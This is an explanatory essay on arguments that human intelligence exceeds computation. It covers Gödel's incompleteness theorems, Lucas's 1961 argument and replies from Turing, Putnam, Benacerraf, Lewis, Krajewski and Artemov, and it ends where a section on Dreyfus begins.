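# Arguments that human intelligence exceeds computation: how they have fared and what an unsettled debate shows

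## What the arguments claim, and the logic they use

People who argue that human intelligence exceeds computation hold that the human mind does something no computer can do. They reject mechanism, the view that a computer could in principle do everything the human mind can do, so their arguments are called anti-mechanist. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that animals are machines and that human minds are not. One of his reasons, as *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (Kashtan, 2020) recounts, was that no machine could arrange its words to fit the meaning of what people say to it. The modern debate dates from 1961, when the philosopher J.R. Lucas based a case against mechanism on a theorem of mathematical logic. Logicians, physicists and computer scientists have argued about it since.

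### Three kinds of claim

People who deny that computers can match the mind make different kinds of claims. A performance claim is that no computer can produce some result that humans produce. Lucas made one when he argued that a human can see the truth of a statement of arithmetic that a given machine cannot prove. An engineering claim is that people cannot build a machine with general intelligence, whether or not one is possible in principle. One example is the argument that nobody will ever write the program because the brain is too complex for anyone to model. An understanding claim is that a computer lacks understanding or consciousness however well it performs. The best-known example is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a person who follows a program for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese.

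These claims depend on different evidence. A machine that produced the disputed result would refute a performance claim, and a machine with general intelligence would refute an engineering claim, but neither would refute Searle's claim about understanding. The claims also have different implications for mechanism. If a performance claim is true, mechanism is false. An engineering claim can be true even if mechanism is true, since the right program might exist without anyone being able to find it. An understanding claim contradicts mechanism only if one counts understanding among the things a mind does.

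*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions among fourteen objections to machine consciousness. It sorts them by whether they concern the outputs a system gives for its inputs, the algorithm that produces those outputs, or the physical make-up of the system running the algorithm. (Bubble sort and merge sort, two procedures for putting a list in order, give the same outputs by different algorithms.) It also grades objections by force, separating serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness from claims that it is impossible. Performance claims belong at the input-output level, and engineering claims usually amount to practical obstacles. The match is loose because every objection in the framework is about consciousness, and so ends in something like an understanding claim. One of the fourteen starts from a performance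 claim: consciousness requires some ability that is not computable, computers lack that ability, so computers are not conscious.

The same complaint can also support different claims, depending on what one assumes about future algorithms. Researchers such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have argued that particular current algorithms lack something that general intelligence needs. As Campero and colleagues point out, this counts against digital minds in general only if one expects every future algorithm to have the same defect; otherwise it is advice about what to build next.

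Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already noticed critics switching from one claim to another. He listed predictions that a machine would never do certain things, such as learn from experience or do something really new, which look like performance claims. He observed that critics are rarely impressed when someone describes a method by which a machine could do one of these things, because any mechanical method seems "really rather base". By then they have given up the performance claim and are making an understanding claim.

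Performance claims are the ones with a mathematical tradition. Rapaport (2022), who takes the mechanist side in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could show some part of cognition to be non-computable. Avron (2020), also a critic of the anti-mechanists, holds in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses* that no theorem can by itself decide a question that is not purely mathematical. If both are right, an anti-mechanist needs both a theorem and a premise about human beings. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the theorems, but they need to be stated exactly because a loose statement of a theorem often includes the premise about human beings without making it explicit.

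### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a machine can check whether a series of lines is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how addition and multiplication work and include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every natural number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction yields one for each property that PA's language can express, but a machine can still check whether a line is an axiom.

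A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. (Philosophers also call an argument sound when it is valid and has true premises.) Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems prove false statements.

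Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 to define precisely what it means to follow a mechanical method. A Turing machine has a finite program and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, and the program determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which instruction comes next. Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out. Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church proposed quite different definitions of a mechanical method at about the same time, but all of them turned out to be equivalent. Real digital computers have finite memory, so they cannot do anything that Turing machines cannot.

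The halting problem is the usual example of a problem that no program can solve. Suppose a program H could take any program and any input and always output, after a finite time, the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. D then does the opposite. If the verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it halts only if the verdict was "runs forever", and it runs forever only if the verdict was "halts". The verdict is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

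The appeal to anti-mechanists is easier to see if we change H so that it sometimes gives no verdict but never gives a wrong one. H can give no verdict on D, since either verdict would be wrong, so D waits forever. A person who follows this reasoning can conclude that D does not halt, a truth that H will never output, and so seems to have outdone the machine. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that H is never wrong, and the person needs a reason to believe that.

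The same limit applies to formal systems. A machine can list all the proofs of a formal system. If a sound system could prove or disprove every statement of the form "program P halts on input x", a machine could solve the halting problem by going through the list until it found a proof or disproof. No machine can solve the halting problem, so for every sound system, there are some of these statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

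### The incompleteness theorems

Gödel had reached incompleteness by another route in 1931, before Turing machines existed. For PA, his first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is that if PA is consistent, there is a statement in the language of arithmetic that PA can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetic statement that expresses its own consistency. Both theorems also hold for every other formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics.

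The proof starts by giving every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers. One formula of arithmetic is true of two numbers exactly when the first is the code of a PA proof of the statement coded by the second. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can prove or refute every particular case of this formula.

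The next step resembles running D on its own text. The formula B(y) is "no number codes a proof of the statement that results from putting the number y into the formula with code y". Like any formula, B(y) has a code, which we can call k. Putting k into B(y) gives B(k), the Gödel sentence of PA, or G for short. B(k) states that PA has no proof of the statement that results from putting k into the formula with code k. That formula is B(y), so the statement is B(k) itself. G is therefore true exactly when PA has no proof of G, and PA can prove this equivalence. People often put this by saying that G asserts its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats that phrase with caution, since the proof needs only the equivalence and G is, on its face, a long statement about numbers.

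Suppose now that PA is consistent, and suppose that it proved G. Then some number would code the proof, PA could verify that it does, and PA would therefore prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, PA would then prove the negation of G. It would have proved both G and not-G, against the supposition. So a consistent PA does not prove G. But "PA has no proof of G" is just what G is equivalent to, and so G is true. (That PA cannot disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Rosser's contribution was a different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

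All of this reasoning began with "suppose that PA is consistent", and it is elementary enough to carry out inside PA. Write Con(PA) for the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Then PA proves

Con(PA) → G.

If PA also proved Con(PA), it could prove G in one more step, but a consistent PA cannot prove G. So a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA), which is the second theorem. A machine that only derives theorems of PA can derive "if PA is consistent, then G", but not that PA is consistent. A human who has followed Gödel's proof knows the same conditional, and needs grounds for believing that PA is consistent to conclude G.

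Mathematicians have such grounds for PA. Its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers, and Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using an induction principle stronger than any in PA. Gödel's theorems allow this because they concern only what a given system can prove. Another machine can also use Gentzen's principle, or one can add G to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves G but has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove.

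One can also add the negation of G to PA as an axiom. If PA is consistent, the resulting theory is consistent too, because PA cannot prove G. But the theory is not sound, since it proves the false statement that some number codes a PA proof of G. So knowing that a machine will never contradict itself is not enough to know that what it proves is true.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, Gödel argued from his theorems that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that humans could not solve them by any method. Diophantine problems ask whether an equation has integer solutions. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four, and x² + y² = 3 has none. Those two are easy to decide, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that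 no mechanical method decides every case.

Let T be the set of true statements of arithmetic, and K the set of arithmetical statements that humans could in principle prove. By Alfred Tarski's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, no formal system has exactly T as its theorems. If K equals T, then no formal system, and so no machine, produces exactly K, and the mind surpasses every machine. If K does not equal T, and humans prove only truths, then there is some truth of arithmetic that humans can never prove.

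Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but he did not claim to have proved its first half. He believed the first half because he thought human reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer. No theorem establishes that premise. *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland 2008) calls it rationalistic optimism and shows that Gödel clearly saw he needed it. In a 1972 note to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel allowed that there may be a theorem-proving machine that "in fact is equivalent to mathematical intuition", though nobody could prove the equivalence. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed in 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians, and was still trying to find an argument for this in 1972.

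Many writers who reject Lucas's argument accept Gödel's disjunction. Leon Horsten and Philip Welch wrote in the introduction to their 2016 volume of essays on it that there is a consensus that Gödel's arguments for it are definitive. Avron does not know where they found this consensus. Three chapters of the volume, by Peter Koellner, Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson, criticise the disjunction severely, and George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and Torkel Franzén had criticised it earlier.

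Avron himself sees no reason to think that K is a definite set. He grants that for any definite set of arithmetical statements, either the set differs from T or no formal system produces exactly that set. This follows trivially from Tarski's theorem and has nothing to do with people. It becomes a claim about people only when K is put in place of "any definite set". But mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Some trust only finitary methods, most are content with ZFC, and some accept further axioms that posit far larger infinite sets. The disagreement affects arithmetic too. Someone certain of one of these strong axioms can also be certain that ZFC together with the axiom is consistent, which is a statement about natural numbers, while a colleague who doubts the axiom has no way of knowing this. A single person's abilities also change over time, so Avron asks whether the disjunction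 is about Gödel's mind at the age of four or at seventy.

A defender can stipulate that K is whatever an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and a fixed standard of proof would prove. If that picks out a definite set, the disjunction holds of it. But the result is then about the idealised mathematician, and Avron has never seen anyone explain how it leads to a conclusion about real ones. This objection seems right, and it makes the disjunction much less interesting. It does little to help mechanists, however. If "what the human mind can do" is too vague for a theorem to apply to, then mechanism is a vague thesis too, and Kashtan observes that its defenders should want it to survive the argument by being true rather than vague.

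### Turing's replies

The idea that a theorem about machines reveals a human advantage is older than Gödel's lecture. By his own later account, the logician Emil Post had the idea in 1921 that once somebody has built the machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Turing named it the mathematical objection and answered it in 1950. He imagined a machine that answers yes-or-no questions, and an interrogator who describes a second machine to it and asks whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the second machine is related to the first in the right way, as D was to H, the first must either answer wrongly or never answer, so the interrogator knows that any answer it gives is wrong.

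Turing's short reply was that the objectors had only asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He did not think this settled the matter, because he took the interrogator's feeling of superiority to be genuine. But he thought the feeling unimportant, because people often give wrong answers themselves, and because the interrogator has beaten only one machine, which some other machine might also beat. There would be, he wrote, "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

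This second reason is weaker than it looks. It would be enough for the anti-mechanist if one person could find, for every machine, a question on which the person succeeds and the machine fails, using a different question for each machine if necessary. To resist this argument, Turing has to doubt that anyone could do so for every machine, including those too complicated for any human to understand. That doubt is reasonable, and it brings back the short reply that the objector must show that a person could do this.

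Turing developed the point about error further outside the 1950 paper. In a 1948 report, which Copeland quotes, he wrote that a machine must sometimes fail to answer if it is never allowed to give a wrong result. In a lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he added that the danger of a mathematician making mistakes is an "unavoidable corollary" of the power to sometimes find an entirely new method, and that the most reliable people do not usually find such methods. If he is right, the objection compares an infallible machine with a fallible human. A machine that is allowed to guess will still give a wrong answer to the question designed to defeat it, but people get questions wrong too. An onlooker who cannot assume that the machine never errs also has to wait for its answer before knowing the right one. This removes one apparent difference between mathematicians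 and machines, though it does not show that mathematicians are machines.

Turing also held that machines could learn, and on Copeland's reading this was the crux of his answer. A mathematician who acquires a new method of proof is afterwards equivalent to a different Turing machine. A mind may therefore be equivalent to some machine at each stage of its life without being equivalent to the same machine throughout. A Gödel sentence for any one machine then shows only that the mind is no longer equivalent to that machine, or never was.

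Gödel objected to this kind of picture. He told Wang that if the overall plan by which one machine gives way to the next is itself mechanical, a single machine can do the work of the whole series, and that machine has a Gödel sentence too. Copeland guesses that Turing would have replied by appealing to chance, since Turing wanted a random element in any machine that learns. Avron replies that mathematicians learn from teachers and from their surroundings, as some robots do, so the fair comparison is between a person and a robot that keeps learning. He sees no Gödelian argument that rules out building a robot with the mathematical abilities Gödel had in his twenties.

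## Lucas, 1961: a Gödel sentence for every machine

J.R. Lucas, a philosopher at Merton College, Oxford, read his case against mechanism to the Oxford Philosophical Society in 1959 and published it two years later. In outline, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues:

1. A machine that does arithmetic works from a fixed stock of assumptions and rules, so there is a formal system whose theorems are exactly the statements the machine can produce as true.
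2. If this system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. Lucas can see that the sentence is true.
4. Lucas can therefore do something the machine cannot, so he is not that machine.

The steps are the same for every machine, so Lucas concludes that neither he nor anyone else who can follow Gödel's proof is a machine.

Lucas set the argument up as a game, because no single truth defeats every machine. The mechanist names a definite machine and claims that it is equivalent to Lucas, and Lucas answers with that machine's Gödel sentence. If the mechanist then improves the machine, Lucas answers with the new machine's Gödel sentence. He compared this to the fact that for every number there is a greater one, although no number is greater than all of them. In a 1990 talk, *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (republished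 2003), he called the argument "a schema for constructing a disproof". He granted that machines do most arithmetic far better than people, and claimed only that each machine differs from the mind in at least one respect and so is not the same as the mind.

### Which machines have a Gödel sentence

Critics have mostly accepted the premise that a machine corresponds to a formal system. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, points out that neural networks, parallel processing and machine learning have not expanded what computers can compute in principle. Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, objects that a Turing machine only prints symbols, which amount to statements of arithmetic only under some code. Under a different code the same machine may correspond to a different formal system, so it has no Gödel sentence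 of its own. Lucas can meet this objection by asking the mechanist to fix a code before he produces the Gödel sentence.

Machines that can withdraw their assertions are a more serious problem for Lucas. Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers had both argued that a model of the mind should be able to make non-deductive inferences. Rogers suggested that it might adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that if definite rules govern what the machine adopts, one can find a Gödel sentence for those rules too. That is right for a machine whose assertions are final. But a machine could assume that every program runs forever, and withdraw the assumption about a program only if that program stops. In the long run it would be right about every program, although nobody could tell which of its current assumptions would last. No machine can list the assumptions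 that last, because such a list could be used to solve the halting problem. They are therefore not the theorems of any formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. Hilary Putnam, whom Krajewski quotes, made the general point in 1995 that programs that can revise their conclusions "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies". Lucas can still restrict the contest to what a person or a machine counts as permanently proved, but his argument then requires mathematicians to have a category of statements that they will never withdraw.

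Lucas also said that if a very complex machine ever answered the Gödel question correctly, it would have "a mind of its own" and would no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. So he did not object to the idea that people might one day build an artificial mind, and he was not making an engineering claim. This exception does not apply to digital computers, though, since a Turing machine can run any program, however complex.

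### Adding the sentence as an axiom

Suppose the mechanist names a machine that derives the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence, G₀. The mechanist's obvious response is to add G₀ to the machine as an axiom. The improved machine derives the theorems of a larger system, PA₁, and can prove G₀ in one line.

But a Gödel sentence concerns proofs in one particular system, and the mechanist has just changed what counts as a proof, because proofs may now cite G₀. "No number codes a PA₁ proof of this sentence" is therefore a new statement of arithmetic, G₁. If PA₁ is consistent, it cannot prove G₁, for the same reason that PA could not prove G₀. Adding G₁ only moves the gap again:

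PA₁ = PA + G₀

PA₂ = PA₁ + G₁

PA₃ = PA₂ + G₂

and so on.

The mechanist can automate this. Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, stresses that Gödel's original proof is constructive and makes no use of the concept of truth. It contains a recipe for writing the sentence down that a program can follow. So a machine can have G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on as axioms from the start. Its system, PA_ω, proves every sentence in the series. Lucas anticipated this reply in 1961. A finite program still generates all those axioms, so PA_ω is a formal system and has a Gödel sentence, G_ω, which is not in the series. If the mechanist adds G_ω, the new system has its own Gödel sentence.

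Mathematicians count the stages of such a process with transfinite ordinals, which continue after an infinite series has ended: ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can name all the ordinals that the mechanist might use. Douglas Hofstadter concluded that a human will also run out of names at some point. Lucas answered that naming the ordinals is the mechanist's problem, because the mind only has to take the next step.

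Lucas is right that he can always answer the next machine, but a machine can do this too. A short program can read the text of any other program and print its Gödel sentence, so in Lucas's place it would give the same answers he does. Lucas would reply, correctly, that this program is not the machine the mechanist named, and that if the mechanist now names it, he will find something it cannot do either. Whoever moves second in this game has the advantage, and Lucas's rules always give him the second move.

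In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), David Lewis examined what Lucas's arithmetic contains. He started with the axioms of PA and added one rule: if a machine can list a set of statements already obtained, one may infer that the set is consistent. Lewis called the result Lucas arithmetic. Everything in it is true, and no machine produces exactly its theorems, so Lucas would not be a machine if he could produce all of it and nothing else. But a derivation in Lucas arithmetic may run through infinitely many steps, and Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas can check every such derivation. Lucas has shown only that he can produce a good deal of Lucas arithmetic, which a machine can also do.

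Lewis returned to Lucas's contest with the mechanist in 1979. He argued that Lucas's answer depends on which machine the mechanist has just accused him of being. A machine's output can also depend on its input, so a fair contest would give the machine the same accusation and compare the two replies. Lucas instead compares what he says after hearing the accusation with what the machine proves without being given it.

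### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Putnam objected to the argument before Lucas published it. Lucas recalls in *The Gödelian Argument* (a 1996 talk, republished 2003) that Putnam raised the objection in a bar in Princeton when Lucas first told him the idea. It appeared in print in 1960. Gödel's proof shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent.

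Computers have since checked the reasoning behind the conditional. Natarajan Shankar used the Boyer–Moore theorem prover to check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. Russell O'Connor did the same in Coq in 2005, and Lawrence Paulson published a machine-checked proof of both theorems in 2014, using Isabelle. In each case a person planned the proof and the software verified that every step followed from the rules. So every step from "the system is consistent" to "its Gödel sentence is true" can be taken by following formal rules. Lucas did not deny this, and in 1990 he wrote out the formal version of the conditional himself.

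Perhaps software that checks a proof does not see anything, but that is a claim about understanding, and it would be just as plausible without Gödel's work. Paul Benacerraf made this point in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, republished 2003) with an imaginary machine named Maud, who can carry out Gödel's argument about herself. If the reply is that no machine can convince itself of anything, he wrote, "we hardly need Gödel's theorems" to tell Maud from a person.

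Lucas must therefore explain how he knows that the machine is consistent. For PA he has Gentzen's proof and the plausibility of the axioms, but he needs to beat every consistent machine, and most of these are nothing like PA. Raatikainen illustrates how much this demands by adding Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as an axiom to a very weak system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is true, the enlarged system is consistent. If it is false, the weak system can verify a counterexample by calculation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other statement that all numbers have some property one can check by calculation, and mathematicians have no such general ability.

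W.V. Quine's set theory New Foundations, proposed in 1937, shows how hard it can be to establish that even one system is consistent. In 1968 Lucas mentioned it as a system whose consistency he might be unable to prove, and in 2020 Krajewski still cited it as one that nobody knew to be consistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved it consistent, and they finished checking the proof in the Lean proof assistant in 2024. For those 87 years, people could follow Gödel's reasoning about New Foundations but could not tell from it whether the system's Gödel sentence was true.

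Lucas's main reply is that he need not determine whether the machine is consistent, because the mechanist has to vouch for it. An inconsistent machine proves everything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, so nobody could seriously propose it as a model of a mind. In his 1996 talk he compared this to Oxford's two public examinations. A machine that the mechanist cannot certify as consistent fails the first, and a certified machine fails the second, because Lucas can then assert its Gödel sentence. He also suggested asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it cannot, there is something it does not prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

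The mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent, or may be wrong about it. No program can list all and only the consistent machines, and Krajewski argues that a mechanist who could always certify correctly would already have a power that no machine has. Lucas replied in 1990 that someone who cannot tell in every case may still be able to tell in some. That is true, but then he can count on winning only in some cases. The mechanist's word also doesn't give Lucas knowledge. If the mechanist is mistaken and Lucas believes him, Lucas asserts a falsehood. If Lucas asserts the Gödel sentence only on condition that the mechanist is right, he is back to the conditional, which the machine can prove too.

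*Satan stultified* (Lucas 1968, republished 2003) gives a version of the argument without an opponent. Lucas supposes that he is some machine T. Since he is consistent, T is consistent. So, still within the supposition, he can see that T's Gödel sentence is true, and T cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The mistake is in "he can see", because T's consistency implies that the sentence is true, but not that Lucas can know it. Similarly, someone who supposes that a sealed box contains a coin can infer that the box is not empty, but not that they can tell this without opening it. Lucas objected that he could not, speaking for himself, say "T is consistent, but I cannot see that its Gödel sentence is true". That would be odd to say, for the same reason that "It is raining and I do not know it" is odd, but both sentences can be true.

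### Being a machine without knowing which

Benacerraf tried to write out the best argument available to Lucas, and found that it led somewhere else. Suppose that some machine W meets three conditions:

- Lucas can prove that W's system contains basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that everything W proves follows from things that he can prove.
- W proves everything that follows from things Lucas can prove.

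Benacerraf uses "prove" in a sense in which nobody can prove a falsehood. So the things Lucas can prove are consistent with each other, and Lucas has just proved that they are. Since he can also prove that W proves nothing beyond what follows from them, he can prove that W is consistent. But W proves everything he does, so W proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent. This contradicts the proof that W is consistent, so no machine meets all three conditions.

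Lucas takes this to show that no machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf pointed out that such a machine may exist if Lucas cannot prove one of the other two things about it. "If I am a Turing machine," he wrote, "then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." Lucas may be a machine whose program is so complicated that, even with a complete printout, he cannot establish that it proves only what he could prove.

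Lucas called this position empty. In his view, a mechanist who says "you are a machine" but will not say which machine has said nothing worth worrying about. But people often know that something exists without being able to identify it. For example, quick tests can prove that a large number has factors without revealing any of them. Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a kind of inconsistency for maintaining that Lucas is some machine when there is an argument against each machine in particular. This accusation assumes that all of those arguments succeed, which Benacerraf denies. If Lucas is a machine, the argument against that machine fails, because Lucas cannot prove what it requires him to prove.

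Lucas said that other mathematicians and computers could help him read such a program, as Michael Dummett had suggested when Lucas first presented the paper in Oxford. They could certainly help him calculate the Gödel sentence, but it is much less clear that they could establish whether the machine is consistent. If they could, the mechanist would ask whether Lucas and his helpers together are equivalent to some larger machine.

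Krajewski illustrates Benacerraf's possibility with a story. People send robots to the Moon, where the robots build further robots. After many generations of mutation and selection, a robot called Luke appears whose mathematical ability is exactly that of Lucas. Luke is a Turing machine, but nobody has written his program in a form anyone can understand. Lucas can say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true. Luke can say the same about himself, and if he has read Lucas, he will probably be tempted to prove himself superior to Lucas.

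As Raatikainen points out, Lucas's argument does refute the combination of three claims: that one particular formal system captures everything people can prove, that people know this with mathematical certainty, and that they know with the same certainty that the system is consistent. But a mechanist doesn't need to make all three. Someone might believe on general scientific grounds that the mind is computational without having any particular program in mind, or might have good but inconclusive evidence for a particular one.

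### Inconsistent people, and a sentence for Lucas

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to a truth that it fails to prove. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw something, and they will not assert just anything.

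This is a good reply to the claim that people are inconsistent in an obvious way, but an inconsistent machine need not behave as Lucas describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. A machine might also contain a contradiction so well hidden that it never comes up. Gottlob Frege's system of logic contained one that went unnoticed until Bertrand Russell found it. Lucas considered this possibility in 1961 and again in 1990, when he conceded that against it "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He objected that it leads to nihilism, because if reason is inconsistent there is no point in arguing for anything, including mechanism. This seems too strong, since mathematicians who relied on an inconsistent set theory around 1900 reasoned well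 nearly all the time, and most of their results still held after the theory was repaired.

Still, few mechanists would want their case to depend on this point. Krajewski, who rejects Lucas's argument, agrees with him that it is very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent. Raatikainen thinks the whole topic is irrelevant, because what people can prove with mathematical certainty is plausibly consistent by definition. He thinks the hard question is whether people can recognise the consistency of any system a mechanist might name.

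Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence that, by the standard Lucas applies to machines, shows a limitation in Lucas too: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it consistently, he does what it rules out, so he has asserted a falsehood. If he cannot consistently assert it, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so.

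The parallel is imperfect because a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers, while Whiteley's sentence mentions a person and refers to itself, and one could deny that it expresses anything definite. But it does show that an outsider can sometimes assert a truth that its subject cannot, and that this need not reflect any difference in intelligence or kind. Even a device that plays a recording of Whiteley's sentence would do something Lucas cannot consistently do.

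### Krajewski's inconsistency theorem

Krajewski makes a stronger objection, arguing that anyone who systematically applies Lucas's method becomes inconsistent, even if they were consistent before. The result has a short proof and generalises one that Bowie published in 1982.

If all the machines are numbered, a method F can take a machine's number n and return a statement of arithmetic, F(n). Krajewski assumes that F is mechanical, that it returns a statement at least whenever machine n is consistent, and that a consistent machine n never proves F(n). The statements do not have to be Gödel sentences, or even true.

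All the answers F gives form a set A. Because F is mechanical, some machine k produces exactly the statements in A. If A is consistent, then machine k is consistent, so F must answer it with a statement that machine k does not produce. But that answer is in A, and machine k produces everything in A. This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent.

No program can give answers for all the consistent machines and none for the others, so a method that covers every consistent machine also gives an answer for some inconsistent one. That machine proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Checking the proof in basic arithmetic confirms this, so anyone who accepts both the sentence and basic arithmetic has contradicted themselves.

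The theorem covers every answer that Lucas's method commits him to, not only the few he would give in a lifetime. A defender is more likely to question the assumption that the method is mechanical, since an anti-mechanist denies that people are limited to mechanical methods. Krajewski replies that Gödel's recipe is mechanical, that Lucas uses it, and that anyone who gives Lucas non-mechanical powers here has assumed the conclusion.

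That reply is fair about the burden of proof, but it does not quite show that Lucas is inconsistent. He could decline to answer until he was satisfied that the machine was consistent. If he decides this by a reliable mechanical test, he avoids contradiction, but he will never answer some consistent machines, and he has not shown that he is not one of them. If he decides it by a judgement that no machine could imitate, he is not a machine, but then the judgement is what distinguishes him, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think he has it. Krajewski accepts that the anti-mechanist may still be right about the mind, but his theorem rules out a systematic method of proving it one machine at a time.

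### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

Both sides have assumed that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. In November 2026 Sergei Artemov, a logician in New York, denied this for PA in *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026). He concluded that Lucas's argument and Roger Penrose's later revision of it fail. Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem but argues that the formula it concerns expresses more than the consistency of PA.

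The usual formula, Con(PA), is a single general statement that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements, one for each number: 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not, and so on. Logicians have long known that PA proves each of these separately, since each needs only a finite check. To deal with the whole series at once, Artemov uses what he calls a selector proof. It has two parts: a program that takes any number n and outputs a PA proof of the statement about n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds.

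If n codes a derivation in PA, the program finds the most complex formula in the derivation. Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. The program picks one that covers the whole derivation and uses it to prove, in order, that each line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not the last line.

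PA therefore proves that for every x, there is a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove that no x codes a proof of 0 = 1. To get from the first statement to the second, PA would need the principle that what it proves about such cases is true. PA can justify this for each particular proof, but not for all of them in one general statement. Artemov explains that his result does not conflict with Gödel's because the proofs the program outputs need more and more of PA's axioms as the derivations become more complex. If some finite part of PA were enough for all of them, PA would prove Con(PA).

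This departs greatly from the standard reading, on which Con(PA) expresses consistency because it is true of the natural numbers exactly when PA is consistent. Artemov says the formula asserts too much. PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain extra, infinitely large "numbers" after the ordinary ones, and within PA "for every x" covers those as well. Real derivations are finite, so none of them corresponds to an extra number. But any general statement in PA covers the extra numbers too, such as the statement that x + y always equals y + x, and logicians ordinarily read those statements as being about the natural numbers. Artemov has found a real difference between two things one might ask PA to prove, though it does not follow that the usual formula is the wrong one.

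Artemov himself raises another problem, about how much a selector proof shows. Suppose a program checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the program writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If n does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the program uses the contradiction to derive that n does not code such a proof. PA can verify that this program always succeeds too, and the same trick works for inconsistent systems. Artemov excludes it on the ground that it does not correspond to a genuine argument for consistency, and he points out that the standard approach also relies on informal judgement to exclude contrived consistency formulas. That is a reasonable defence of his definition, but it means that the reason to believe PA is consistent comes from the informal argument about truth, which someone with doubts about PA's axioms would not accept.

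The effect on Lucas's argument is smaller than Artemov claims. Lucas needs only one particular sentence that a consistent machine cannot produce, and Artemov agrees that PA cannot produce Con(PA). His result does show more exactly where a person goes beyond PA. PA can prove that it has a proof of every statement in the series, and a person also concludes that they are all true. That step relies on trusting PA, which a programmer can build into another machine as an extra rule. The new machine proves Con(PA) but not the corresponding formula for itself.

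## Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972: skill that rules cannot capture

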